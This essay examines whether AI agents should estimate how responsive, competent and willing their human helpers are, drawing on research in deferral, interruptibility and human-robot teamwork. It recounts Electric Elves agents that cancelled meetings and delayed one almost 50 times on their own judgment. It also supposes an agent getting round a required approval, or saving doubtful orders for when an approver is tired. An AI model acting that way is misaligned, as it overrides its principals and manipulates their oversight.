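# Should AI agents model the reliability of the humans they depend on?

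## What a reliability model is and why an agent would have one

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, such as searching records, filling in forms, sending messages and placing orders. Most agents eventually need a person to answer a question, approve a step or carry a box, and the result then depends on how that person does their part. A reliability model is the agent's estimate of how likely a particular person is to do what the agent needs, correctly and on time. The estimate may be a stored number, or it may be only implicit in how the agent treats the person.

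In an invented example, an agent does the purchasing for a small hospital. It tracks stock, compares suppliers and places routine orders. Two staff members, Ana and Ben, answer its questions about what the wards need, and one of them must approve any order above a set sum. Ana is usually right but slow to reply, while Ben replies quickly but is sometimes wrong. Chloe, a contractor, collects urgent supplies from a depot and delivers them.

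### Answering, being right, being willing

A ward requests twice its usual number of surgical gloves, and the agent has an hour to find out whether the request is a mistake before the supplier stops taking orders. Ana would know, but she probably won't see the question until the next morning. Her weak point is responsiveness, the chance that a person answers a request, and how soon. (Robotics papers often call this "availability".) Ben replies within four minutes that the request is a mistake, but he is wrong, because the ward opened six new beds earlier that day. His weak point is competence, the chance that a person who responds is right or succeeds at the task. By evening the ward is short of gloves, and the agent asks Chloe to fetch some from the depot at eleven at night. She answers at once and has made the trip dozens of times without a fault, but she declines because the fee does not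 cover a night drive. The problem here is willingness, whether a person who could do the task will choose to do it.

The three parts combine by multiplication. The chance that the agent gets what it needs is the chance that the person responds in time, times the chance that a person who has responded agrees, times the chance that a person who has agreed gets it right. With some made-up figures, and on the assumption that Ana and Ben always agree to answer because answering is part of their job:

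| Request | Responds in time | Agrees | Gets it right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, one-hour deadline | 0.40 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Ben, one-hour deadline | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Ana, one-day deadline | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Ben, one-day deadline | 0.99 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Chloe, night delivery | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.28 |

Ben is the better person to ask when the deadline is an hour away, and Ana when it is a day away, so neither is simply more reliable. An agent that kept only the overall figure in the last column would also lose the difference in how they fail. Ana fails by not answering, which the agent can notice, while Ben fails by giving a wrong answer that looks right.

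Research on human-robot teams reaches a similar view. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Delft, argues that what makes a person trustworthy varies with the task. If success requires only being somewhere on time, punctuality may be the only trait that matters. The dissertation also separates whether a person can do a task from whether they will. An earlier paper, *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023), takes its version of that distinction from older work on software agents that rely on one another. In that paper, willingness covers everything except ability that affects whether the person will do the task. This groups Ana's silence with Chloe's refusal, which is a drawback in practice because the remedies differ. The agent can deal with Ana's delay by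 asking her earlier, but asking Chloe earlier would not have raised the fee.

### What it is easily confused with

In the robotics literature, "artificial trust" is an agent's belief about how far a person can be relied on for a given task, where a belief is just an estimate that the agent computes or stores. The term is easy to misread because most research on trust and AI studies whether people trust machines, and whether they trust them too much. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) describes human trust in AI as well studied and AI trust in humans as far less understood. The two affect each other. Centeio Jorge defends the proposition that an agent's trust in a person changes the person's trust in the agent. If Ana notices that the purchasing agent no longer sends her questions, she may well stop reading the other messages it sends.

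An employer's appraisal is closer to a reliability model. An appraisal measures someone against the standards of a job, usually over a long period, and affects pay, promotion and dismissal. The purchasing agent's estimate concerns one act, whether Ana will answer this question by four o'clock, and affects what the agent does next. Software can blur this distinction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, discusses the systems that ride-hailing and logistics firms use to assign work. These systems also set performance metrics and enforce norms of behaviour, and a growing literature links them to worse jobs, stress and health risks. A hospital could likewise read the agent's figures for Ben at his annual review, so keeping a reliability model separate from an appraisal depends on a decision about who may use the figures.

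Agents also model what people like and want, and most users will have met this kind of model first. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic systems as actively modelling the people they work with by encoding preferences, inferring intent and anticipating responses. The guiding scenario in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research community on autonomous agents, is a personal assistant that learns how its user likes to arrange a week. An agent uses a preference model to work out what would serve Ana well and a reliability model to estimate what she will do. The two overlap at willingness, since Chloe's dislike of night driving is a preference and also the best predictor of her answer. But an agent usually tries to satisfy a preference, while a forecast of refusal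 can just as easily lead it to stop asking.

### Stored scores and implicit estimates

The table above is an explicit model. Someone can see that Ben's competence is set at 0.80, ask where the number came from and have it corrected. Centeio Jorge favours explicit, interpretable numbers because they let other people understand and challenge the agent's reasoning. An agent built on a language model can work without a table. It reads messages and records about a person, and its next action reflects what it has read.

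Lerman and Dover tested how strongly this happens. They gave five language models from OpenAI and Google short descriptions of people and asked for decisions: how to rate a senior manager, how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to someone founding a nonprofit, how many days to travel with a guide, and how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. A model in the loan task need not compute a trust score, because the size of the loan implies one. Across 43,200 simulations, they varied the person's competence, benevolence and integrity, as well as age, gender and religion. The models' decisions followed the descriptions closely and changed more with them than people's did. When the manager's described competence changed from low to high, the models' rating rose by 3.58 points on average, against 1.57 points among human participants. Demographic details also affected the models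 more. Some models consistently favoured older applicants and men for loans, while the human participants showed weaker and less consistent biases.

The study tested 2025 models that differed considerably from one another, so its figures can't be assumed to hold for whatever model the hospital runs. The descriptions were also written to signal a trait, and a real mailbox is much messier. The study shows that models form an estimate of a person without being asked and that the estimate changes their decisions, but not whether such estimates are accurate for any particular person.

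Even so, the result matters for policy. Suppose the hospital forbids the agent to score staff. The developers delete the table of scores, which Ben could have inspected, but the agent still reads his messages, including two apologies for wrong orders. It may then check his answers twice and Ana's once, even though it stores no score for either of them. Mirsky and colleagues suggest combining a language model, which proposes interpretations of a person, with a separate, explicit structure that records the evidence, uncertainty and history behind them. That would make inconsistencies visible, but it would not ensure that the language model acts only on what the structure contains.

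An explicit score can look better founded than it is. Centeio Jorge and colleagues point out that human trustworthiness has no ground truth to check a model against. They propose judging a model by the decisions it leads to, compared with those of agents that always trust, never trust or trust at random. For responsiveness, the difficulty seems smaller than they suggest, since a timestamp shows when Ana replied. It is real for competence, because nobody may ever learn whether an answer was right. It is worse for willingness, which the agent cannot see and can only infer from cues, meaning observable acts and records.

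### Dependence, and on whom

An agent has a reason to estimate a person's reliability only when it needs that person to do something it cannot do, or is not allowed to do, alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agentic AI, lists what agents need from people: missing information, approval of irreversible actions, rulings when policies conflict, credentials, physical work, and responsibility for judgments the system cannot make.

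An agent needs people for some items on that list because it can't do them itself. The purchasing agent has no hands, so it needs Chloe. It could place a large order itself, since it holds the login for the supplier's website, but the hospital has decided that Ana or Ben must approve large orders first. An agent that tried to get round Ana because she was slow would defeat the purpose of that rule. Dependence also comes in degrees. If Ben can answer a question too, the agent depends less on Ana for the answer. If an order needs nobody's approval, Ana's habits don't affect it, and the agent has no reason to estimate them.

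What the agent owes a person may depend on their relationship. When Ben answers a question about gloves, he is a teammate working on the same problem as the agent, and he may need things from it in return. When he approves or blocks an order, he has authority over the agent, meaning that his right to decide doesn't depend on how likely he is to decide well. Chloe sells a service and can turn down a job, and a low estimate of her reliability may cost her income without her ever learning that the estimate exists. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists consent, compensation and dispute resolution among the issues that arise once an agent hires people through a market.

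Such hiring is still uncommon. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software agents offer people money for errands. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) reports that the MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare counted 779 listings, of which 676 (87%) were labeled "human" and only 72 named an agent or bot as the poster. Nobody outside the company can verify the labels. An earlier study, cited in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, attributed 99 of 303 listings to automated channels. Both counts could be right, since the site's founder told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

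### Why the question arises now

People who oversee agents increasingly oversee several at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at a research organisation who regularly run coding agents in parallel. Eight of them most often ran three sessions at a time, and the developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or was waiting for their input. This is a small group of enthusiasts in one trade, so the figure of three is weak evidence about hospitals. But divided attention can delay replies there too. If five other agents also send requests to Ana, her slowness may have more to do with that load than with her.

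Load can affect the quality of an answer as well as its timing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence of "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Better tools can help, but it seems easier to speed up people's replies than to improve their judgment. In a second study, Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a dashboard that showed which agents needed them. The developers' throughput on short coding tasks rose by 63%, and at peak they supervised one more agent on average, but they did not report significantly more control over the work.

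If an agent has no estimate of Ana's responsiveness, it can only wait when she doesn't answer or send the request again, which lengthens her queue. With an estimate, it can ask earlier, combine several questions into one message, or save for Ana the questions that only she can answer. Tomašev and colleagues therefore hold that agents need good models of the capabilities of the people they delegate work to. The same estimate also has less welcome uses, so the question of whether agents should model reliability is better split into three: whether the agent may form the estimate, what evidence it may use, and what it may do with the result.

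The answers can differ even for a single fact about Ana. The agent can work out from the times of her replies that she handles most of its requests after five o'clock. Her calendar or door badge records would make the estimate more accurate, but Ana could object to the agent reading those and still accept that it keeps track of its own messages. The agent can use the estimate to send Monday's question on Friday, so that she has time for it. It can also use the estimate to hold back a doubtful order until the end of the day, when she is tired and approves whatever is in front of her. Ana can object to that use without objecting to the estimate.

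## Estimating whether a person will answer in time

An agent that asks someone a question also has to decide how long to wait for the answer. A research group at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, when it gave software agents some of its own office tasks. The system, called Electric Elves, gave each member an assistant named Friday, which moved meetings when its user was running late, offered its user as a speaker for research meetings and ordered lunch. The retrospective *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) reports that almost a dozen agents ran from June through December.

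The decision Friday made most often, whether its user would make the next meeting on time, was also its hardest. The user usually knew the answer, while Friday had only a calendar and some signs of where the user was. But Friday could decide at once, and the other people due at the meeting needed to hear from either Friday or the user.

### Five minutes and four failures

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the group's first attempts. Friday learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make alone and which to hand over. Once it had handed one over, it waited for as long as the user took to reply, while colleagues waited in the meeting room without news. The researchers then changed Friday so that it made the decision itself if the user did not reply within five minutes.

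This was an improvement, but when the agents began to run around the clock, four things went badly wrong. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from earlier examples. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose something. Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it was correctly applying a learned rule that didn't factor in the nuisance to everyone else. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after a timeout.

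Only two of the four failures involved the time limit. The other two were errors in Friday's own judgment. A perfect forecast of reply times would not have saved the meeting with the director, since Friday apparently never asked about it, and would not have prevented the 50 delays. An agent has to know how good its own judgment is before it can tell whether a person's answer is worth waiting for.

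### What waiting is worth

The group replaced the fixed limit with a calculation. It has four inputs: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the person is likely to reply, what it costs to leave the matter open, and whether the agent can buy more time. For the plan "ask, wait until time T, then act", and with decision quality held constant to keep things simple, the expected utility is

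EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) · [H − W(t)] dt + S(T) · [A − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the chance that no reply has come by T. H is the expected quality of the human's decision, and A is that of the agent's own. Both account for the chance of a mistake and how serious it would be. W(t) is the total loss from leaving the matter undecided until t. The first term covers cases where the person answers before the limit, and the second covers cases where the agent stops waiting and decides for itself.

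For an agent built on a language model, W(t) can also include computation, because the agent uses more of it each time it checks for a reply. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a shared task board for agents, which avoids most of this computation. The agent posts its question, stops, and starts again when the reply arrives, which takes two turns of the model whether the wait lasts a minute or a week. W(t) then only has to include the harm that delay does to the task.

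Suppose the hospital's supplier has run out of the ward's usual gloves and offers a substitute. The hospital lets the agent decide such things alone, but Ana knows the wards better. (Orders that need her approval are different because her silence may not count as permission.) Her decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4. Other hospitals are buying up the stock, so each minute of waiting reduces the value of either decision by 0.5. Suppose Ana's reply times follow an exponential distribution, which means that she is equally likely to reply in the next minute however long the agent has already waited.

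Suppose Ana's decision is worth 10, the agent's own decision is worth 4, and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5. The agent should wait only if Ana's reply rate per minute, multiplied by the gap of 6, exceeds 0.5. If she takes 10 minutes on average, her reply rate is 0.1 a minute and the expected gain is 0.6 a minute, so the agent should wait. Waiting is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average, compared with 4 for acting alone. If she takes 15 minutes on average, the expected gain falls to 0.4 a minute and waiting is worth only 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the agent should act alone. The two options are equal when her average is 12 minutes.

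A five-minute limit is the wrong choice in both cases. With an average reply time of ten minutes, asking and then giving up after five is worth 4.39, less than continuing to wait. With an average of 15 minutes, it is worth 3.57, less than not asking. If the reply rate and the loss per minute of waiting both stay constant, waiting another minute has the same expected value after the limit as before it, so an agent that was right to start waiting has no reason to stop. In *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, Achlioptas and Horvitz prove a more general version for a related problem, how long to hold back a message from someone who is busy. If one of the two rates always stays above the other, the best policy is either to act now or to wait forever.

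A time limit makes sense when one of the rates changes. For the meetings that Electric Elves handled, Scerri and colleagues modelled the harm from a user's silence as growing exponentially while people waited. For a small meeting whose user was in the office, they calculated a value of 14.8 for acting alone, −277 for asking and waiting without limit, and 41.9 for asking and then taking the decision back at the best moment.

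The agent's estimate of the reply rate can also change while it waits. The users of Electric Elves took about five minutes on average to answer at their workstations, and about an hour when Friday reached them on a handheld device. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks Ana is equally likely to be at her desk, with an average reply time of five minutes, or out on the wards, with an average of an hour. Each minute without a reply makes it more likely that she is out. After about three minutes, her estimated reply rate is too low to justify more waiting, so the best plan is to ask, wait three minutes and then act if she hasn't replied. This plan is worth 4.2, barely more than the 4 from not asking. If the agent knew where she was, it would wait when she was at her desk, which is worth 7.5, and act alone when she was out, which is worth 4. These average 5.75, so in this example finding out where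 Ana is helps far more than setting the best time limit.

### Buying time

Friday could also delay a meeting by 15 minutes to give its user longer to reply. Suppose the purchasing agent can pay the glove supplier 1 to hold the stock for 15 minutes, during which waiting costs nothing. If Ana still hasn't answered by then, the agent either keeps waiting or acts alone, whichever is better from that point.

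| Ana's average reply time | Act alone | Ask and wait until she answers | Ask, then act after 5 minutes | Pay 1 for 15 free minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 | 9.50 | 9.46 | 9.00 |
| 10 minutes | 4 | 5.00 | 4.39 | 7.88 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 6.79 |
| 2 hours | 4 | −50.00 | 1.80 | 3.71 |

If Ana takes 15 minutes to reply on average, the option to buy more time changes the agent's best choice from leaving her alone to asking her. But the fee is wasted if she would have answered within a minute anyway, or if she doesn't answer in the extra 15 minutes either. Scerri and colleagues also found in their model that buying time is worth most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high.

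Two hours is close to Ana's usual reply time, since a 40% chance of a reply within an hour implies an average of just under two hours. So on an ordinary day, the agent shouldn't ask her about the gloves once the stock has started to run out. The easier remedy is to ask her before delay does any harm, for instance when the supplier's stock first looks low.

The group implemented its version of the calculation in Friday as a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning several steps ahead when each step's outcome is uncertain. Planning ahead lets Friday choose one long delay over a string of short ones. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users during the seven months. About half of most users' meetings moved, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. After the switch, none of the four failures happened again.

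That is a good result, though the researchers built, used and judged the system themselves, with no comparison group. Part of the repair was also cruder than the theory. The new version put an infinite penalty on moving the same meeting a fourth time, which rules out 50 delays whatever the forecasts are. Users could also add prohibitions, and some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. The calculation assumed that any user who replied would be right.

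One of Friday's decisions needed very little modelling. The agents picked speakers for research meetings by auction, and bids arrived at about the same pace each time. When the researchers replaced the planner with three lines of code for "ask, then act", the auctions closed within a few hours of when the planner would have closed them. A detailed estimate of responsiveness is worth having only where responsiveness varies, as Ana's does with the hour and with whether she is at her desk.

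### Sensing whether someone is free

Friday inferred its user's location from cues, including data from a GPS device, and this somewhat reduced the user's privacy. Such cues can also mislead, and in one case an agent concluded that a user was absent when the user was present and reading on paper.

The error was probably not unusual. Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), recorded 602 hours of audio and video in the offices of four university administrators. When the administrators were in, they were handling papers at 28.0% of the sampled moments and using the keyboard at 22.6%. A program that monitored only the keyboard would have failed to detect their presence at more than three-quarters of those moments.

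The recordings were meant to test whether simple sensors could detect when a person should not be disturbed. About twice an hour, a computer asked the administrators to rate how interruptible they were, and in 32% of 672 cases the rating was the lowest possible. That figure includes 54 cases in which the administrator heard the question but did not answer, nearly always because of a phone call or a visitor. A statistical model that used cues such as talking and phone use distinguished these least interruptible moments from the rest with 82.4% accuracy. People who watched the recordings were right 76.9% of the time, and a program that always guessed "can be interrupted" would have scored 68%. The model's improvement over that guess is moderate, and its data were clean because people had coded the cues by hand from the recordings.

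At Microsoft Research, Eric Horvitz and colleagues had worked on forecasting when a person would next be available. Their email system, Priorities, forwarded urgent messages to a user's mobile device once the user had been away for a fixed period, much like Friday's five minutes. A later version estimated how long the user would probably be gone, given the time already away, the hour, the day of the week and the calendar. If a long absence was likely, it forwarded the message immediately. In *Coordinate* (2002), Horvitz, Koch and colleagues extended the method to several devices and to meetings. They trained a model on 559 appointments from only one person's calendar and tested it on the next 100. It was right about attendance 92% of the time, and about whether a meeting was low, medium or high in interruptibility 81% of the time. The person attended 64% of all the appointments, so the attendance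 forecast was much more accurate than always guessing that the person would attend.

Forecasts for individuals need a lot of data about them. For *BusyBody* (2004), Horvitz, Koch and Apacible had a program interrupt four colleagues at intervals to ask whether they were busy. The resulting models reached accuracies of 0.87 and 0.85 for the two people with more than 1,400 recorded moments, but only about 0.70 for the two with fewer than 800. The participants found the questions somewhat annoying, but their answers let the program price an interruption by multiplying the chance that a person was busy by the cost that person had set for being disturbed. One participant set that cost at a dollar, so a 70% chance of being busy made an interruption cost 70 cents. The purchasing agent could subtract a similar figure from the value of asking Ana, since a question interrupts her even when she answers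 quickly.

An agent often loses little time by holding a question until the person is free. In data from 113 Microsoft employees, Achlioptas and Horvitz found that busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average and that most ended within a minute or two. Those employees were at their computers, however, and counted as busy under rules they had set themselves, such as having a certain program open. A nurse manager on a ward round is busy for much longer.

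These older studies predicted whether a person was present or busy, which is not quite the same as whether the person will answer. Ana can be at her desk with nothing urgent to do and still leave the agent's message for later. Newer work in software development measures responses more directly. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as an AI assistant offered them suggestions. They engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at a natural break, such as just after saving finished work to the project, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that withholds suggestions while a developer is typing fast or making many corrections.

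A person may also respond without being asked. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working with a web-browsing agent on 400 tasks, and trained language models to predict when the user would step in. Training made the models 61.4 to 63.4% more accurate. Some users rarely stepped in, while others took over late and kept control. An agent that expects Ana to catch its mistakes unprompted would therefore need to know which sort of user she is.

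### Several agents waiting for one person

Each Friday agent had its own user, but when several agents share one person, their questions compete. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, excludes long gaps in an agent's activity from its measure of working time because the agent is often just waiting for its user. It also reports that the total daily running time of agents used by the heaviest users inside OpenAI had grown by nearly 88% since early April 2026.

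*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies what a group of agents should do when they share one person who is only sometimes available. Its running example, which closely resembles the hospital's situation, is a procurement manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. Each agent lacks one piece of information. The agent can search old records for it, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The manager answers at most one question per period, and an agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer first.

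An agent's willingness to keep searching should fall with every failure, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p · α · (1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p · (1 − α)ᵏ]

where p is the chance that the answer is in the records at all, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with a probability of 0.30, and after four failures the figure is down to 0.04.

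Suppose an agent has already asked, has no other work to do, and finds the person unavailable. It should search again as long as

q(k) · (η + w/a) > c

where η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of one period's delay, a is the chance that the person is available in any period, and c is the cost of a search. The person's responsiveness enters through a. If η and w are both 1, a search costs 0.1 and Ana is available half the time, the agent should give up after five failed searches. If she is available only one period in ten, it should give up after seven.

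Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking its question sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. In one of their settings, one extra unit of work raises the person's chance of answering from 0.50 to 0.75. A hospital that rated its agents by how seldom they bothered Ana could therefore reward the wrong ones.

Agents that share a person also cannot set their priorities separately. Suppose a question about gloves is urgent, and the records contain the answer with a probability of 0.75. A question about dressings is less urgent, and the probability that the records contain its answer is only 0.10. If these are the only two questions, Ana should answer the one about gloves first, for an expected total loss of 6.10, against 6.14 for the other order. Now add a question about a bed frame, which matters least but which only Ana can answer. She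 should then start with the dressings, for an expected total loss of 7.36 against 7.65, because a search will probably settle the gloves question in the meantime and leave her free for the bed frame. The third question reverses the order of the first two, although nothing about them has changed. Wang and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to prove that no rule that scores each task separately can always pick the right question.

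Their alternative calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other by sharing the person, and uses the sum of these delays to choose the next step. They tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, where its average cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible. It cost 18.2% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 28.7% less than searching once and then asking, and 30.6% less than asking in random order.

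Those three rules are crude, so the comparison overstates the new method's advantage. Wang and colleagues' method beat a policy that weighs costs carefully for each task but ignores competition between tasks by only 1.1% on average. So for a handful of tasks, most of the saving comes from each agent deciding sensibly whether to ask. Coordination matters more as the queue grows, and with 48 tasks the advantage over the same policy was 12.1%.

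It also matters more when the person is hard to reach. One trial gave language-model agents procurement tasks and a scripted manager. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were cheap, the method saved 27.2% compared with always asking. It saved nothing when the manager was always available and searches were expensive.

The method depends on an estimate of the person's availability, but errors in that estimate usually do little harm. In tests on 144 of the simulated sets, the method's average cost was 0.10% above the optimum with correct inputs. When it underestimated availability by 0.2, the average rose to 0.74% above the optimum, and the worst case was 10.3%. With the same underestimate, the policy that ignored competition did slightly better. A rough estimate of Ana's responsiveness would probably be enough for most purposes, but an agent that wrongly assumes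 she is unreachable may search for a long time while she is at her desk.

The model treats a person's availability as random and independent in each period. But Ana goes through most of the agent's messages after five o'clock, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to answer several questions in one sitting. Agents that depend on someone like this should have their questions ready when the sitting starts.

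A more serious limitation is that the model treats every answer as correct, as Friday's planner did with its users' answers. Ben is then always a better person to ask than Ana, because he is available more often. His quick but wrong answer about the ward's gloves would have counted as resolving the question.

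## Estimating whether a person will be right

A robot that is lost in an office building can ask someone in the nearest office where it is, but that person may be out, too busy to reply, or wrong. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) presents a planning model for such a robot that separates the chance of getting an answer from the chance that the answer is right, so the robot no longer treats a quick helper who is often wrong as the best person to ask.

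The model describes each office worker with three numbers. Availability, α, is the probability that the person gives any answer before the robot stops waiting, a simple form of responsiveness. Accuracy, η, is competence, the probability that an answer is correct. The cost of asking, λ, covers the person's time and the interruption, and it varies between people.

Rosenthal and colleagues also point out that a robot can reduce the noise in a sensor by taking several readings, but a person who gets the same question again will give the same answer. If Ben is wrong about the gloves, sending him a second message won't reveal the mistake.

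### A robot between two offices

The researchers tested the model on a small invented problem. The robot starts in a corridor and heads for one of two offices. Its steering is poor, so it reaches the intended office 75% of the time and otherwise ends up in the other, and it can't tell which it has reached. Each office has two exits. One leads to a reward of 10 and the other to a loss of 10, and the good exit in one office is the bad exit in the other. A responsive helper, who answers 70% of requests, sits in one office, and a quiet helper, who answers 40%, sits in the other. The robot loses 1 for each answer it gets and nothing when a request goes unanswered.

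Rosenthal and colleagues do not give the expected reward of each plan, but it follows from these numbers if the robot can ask once. The middle column below shows the expected reward if both helpers are always right. The last column shows it if they are right 80% of the time and otherwise name the other office.

| Plan | Helpers always right | Helpers right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | 5.000 | 5.000 |
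| Head for the responsive helper and ask | 6.375 | 4.375 |
| Head for the quiet helper and ask | 8.025 | 6.125 |

The robot does better to head for the helper who is less likely to answer. If the helpers are always right, it then gets an answer 47.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7) and earns 10 − 1 = 9. When nobody answers, the robot is six-sevenths certain that it reached the intended office, because the quiet helper often doesn't answer, and it picks its exit accordingly. Its expected reward is 0.475 × 9 + 0.525 × 10 × (6/7 − 1/7) = 8.025. If it heads for the responsive helper instead, silence leaves it only 60% certain that it reached the intended office, because that helper would probably have answered.

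The robot takes the bad exit only when it enters the wrong office and nobody there answers, so it does better when the responsive helper is in the office it might enter by mistake.

The last column shows why an agent should estimate accuracy separately. When helpers are right 80% of the time, going to the responsive one and asking is worse than not asking. The robot was already 75% sure of where it was, and its original guess remains the more likely one even if the helper contradicts it. The answer can't change what the robot does, so the effort of getting it is wasted. The purchasing agent would waste Ben's time in the same way if it asked him about an order it was going to place whatever he said.

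### What an unanswered request costs

This model has no penalty for an unanswered request because the researchers assume that the request did not bother the person. They add that the robot can therefore take more risks when choosing whom to try to ask.

The assumption is doubtful. When the administrators in Fogarty and colleagues' study ignored a question, they were nearly always on the phone or with a visitor, which is probably when a request is most annoying. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about helping a robot that could not press lift buttons or make coffee. How often the robot had asked them in the past week, and how recently, both had a statistically significant effect on whether they expected to help again. These were predictions about an imagined robot, but they bear on unanswered requests too,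 since those also add to how often the robot has asked. The planner in this later paper therefore tracks how often and how recently each person has helped, along with their expertise.

In the two-office problem, the correction makes little difference. If an unanswered request also carried a penalty of 1, the three plans with accurate helpers would be worth 5, 6 and 7.5, in the same order as before. The penalty for an unanswered request would have to be nearly six times the penalty for an answered one before the robot did better by not asking. The assumption that unanswered requests carry no penalty matters more over months, because an agent that makes it may keep sending questions to someone who is already ignoring it.

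### Learning the numbers on the job

A robot in a new building has no data on anyone's availability or accuracy. Rosenthal and colleagues' algorithm starts with assumed values, makes the best plan for them and corrects them as it goes. The robot sometimes follows the plan and sometimes takes a random action to gather evidence. After each question, it updates its running averages. It makes a new plan only when the results differ significantly from the assumed values, using a statistical test at the 95% level.

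A lost robot can't always identify the person it has asked for help. If it calculates a 75% chance that it is in one office and nobody answers, it attributes three-quarters of the silence to that office's occupant and a quarter to the other. Over 5,000 simulated runs, with both availabilities initially set to zero, the algorithm estimated one helper's availability at 67%, when it was really 70%, and the other's at 41%, when it was really 40%. The researchers warn that the estimates may never become exact, because someone who always answers will still get some of the blame for a neighbour who never does. This could explain why the first estimate was too low and the second too high, though both errors are small enough to be chance.

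The purchasing agent knows whom it has written to, so it would not have this problem with availability, but it would have a similar one with accuracy. Nobody tells the robot where it really was, so it scores each answer against its own estimate of its position. A helper who correctly tells the robot that it is somewhere unexpected gets a lower score. Similarly, if the agent is fairly sure that a double order of gloves is a mistake and Ana says it is genuine, this kind of scoring would lower her accuracy score for giving the only useful answer.

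For a more realistic test of the planning model, the researchers used availability data from a study of 78 offices in their own building. The planned route to a laboratory was longer than the shortest one because it passed more people likely to be in their offices. The researchers did not run the learning algorithm on a physical robot.

### Error rates without known answers

Several clinicians may record different things about the same patient, and nobody can say for certain who is right. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each clinician's error rate without knowing the correct answers, as long as the clinicians' records cover some of the same patients.

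Their method starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority view, and works out how often each observer differs from it. It then estimates the true answers again, giving more weight to observers who have made fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. It also produces a table for each observer, showing how often they say one thing when another is true. The hospital would care which kind of error a person makes, because calling a genuine order a mistake leaves a ward short, while approving a mistaken one only leaves it with extra stock.

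An agent can sometimes estimate how often people are right without knowing any of the correct answers, by comparing how often they agree. Suppose Ana, Ben and a ward clerk each answer the same few hundred yes-or-no questions. Ana and Ben agree on 77% of them, Ana and the clerk on 72.5%, and Ben and the clerk on 65%. If each person errs independently, is equally likely to err on a yes or a no, and is right more often than not, the only accuracies that fit are 95% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 75% for the clerk. If x is twice a person's accuracy minus one, any two people agree with probability (1 + x₁x₂)/2, so the three agreement rates give three equations that determine the three accuracies.

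The method fails with only Ana and Ben. If they agree on 77% of questions, Ana could be right 95% of the time and Ben 80%, but the reverse fits equally well.

The method's weakest assumption is that people make mistakes independently. Suppose that Ben and the clerk both use the same out-of-date stock list, so they make many of the same mistakes and agree on 90% of the questions, but all three people are as accurate as before. The same equations now give 99% for Ben, 91% for the clerk and 78% for Ana. Ana is the most accurate of the three, but she is ranked last because the method treats agreement between Ben and the clerk as independent evidence that they are right. Asking more questions would not help, because the error comes from the assumption.

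The method also needs several people to answer the same question, which is a problem when the point of asking is to save time. A hospital could reasonably use it for an occasional check on a batch of old orders. The agent could add its own guesses to people's answers, but if it reads the same stock list as Ben, its guesses would make his figure look even better.

### Which cases to hand over

A single accuracy figure for Ben hides the fact that he knows some subjects better than others. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that deals with this. A system learns from past cases both how to decide for itself and when to pass a case to a person. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with first framing the problem. In its simplest form, the ideal rule is to hand over a case x when

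P(person is right about x) − cost of asking > P(system is right about x)

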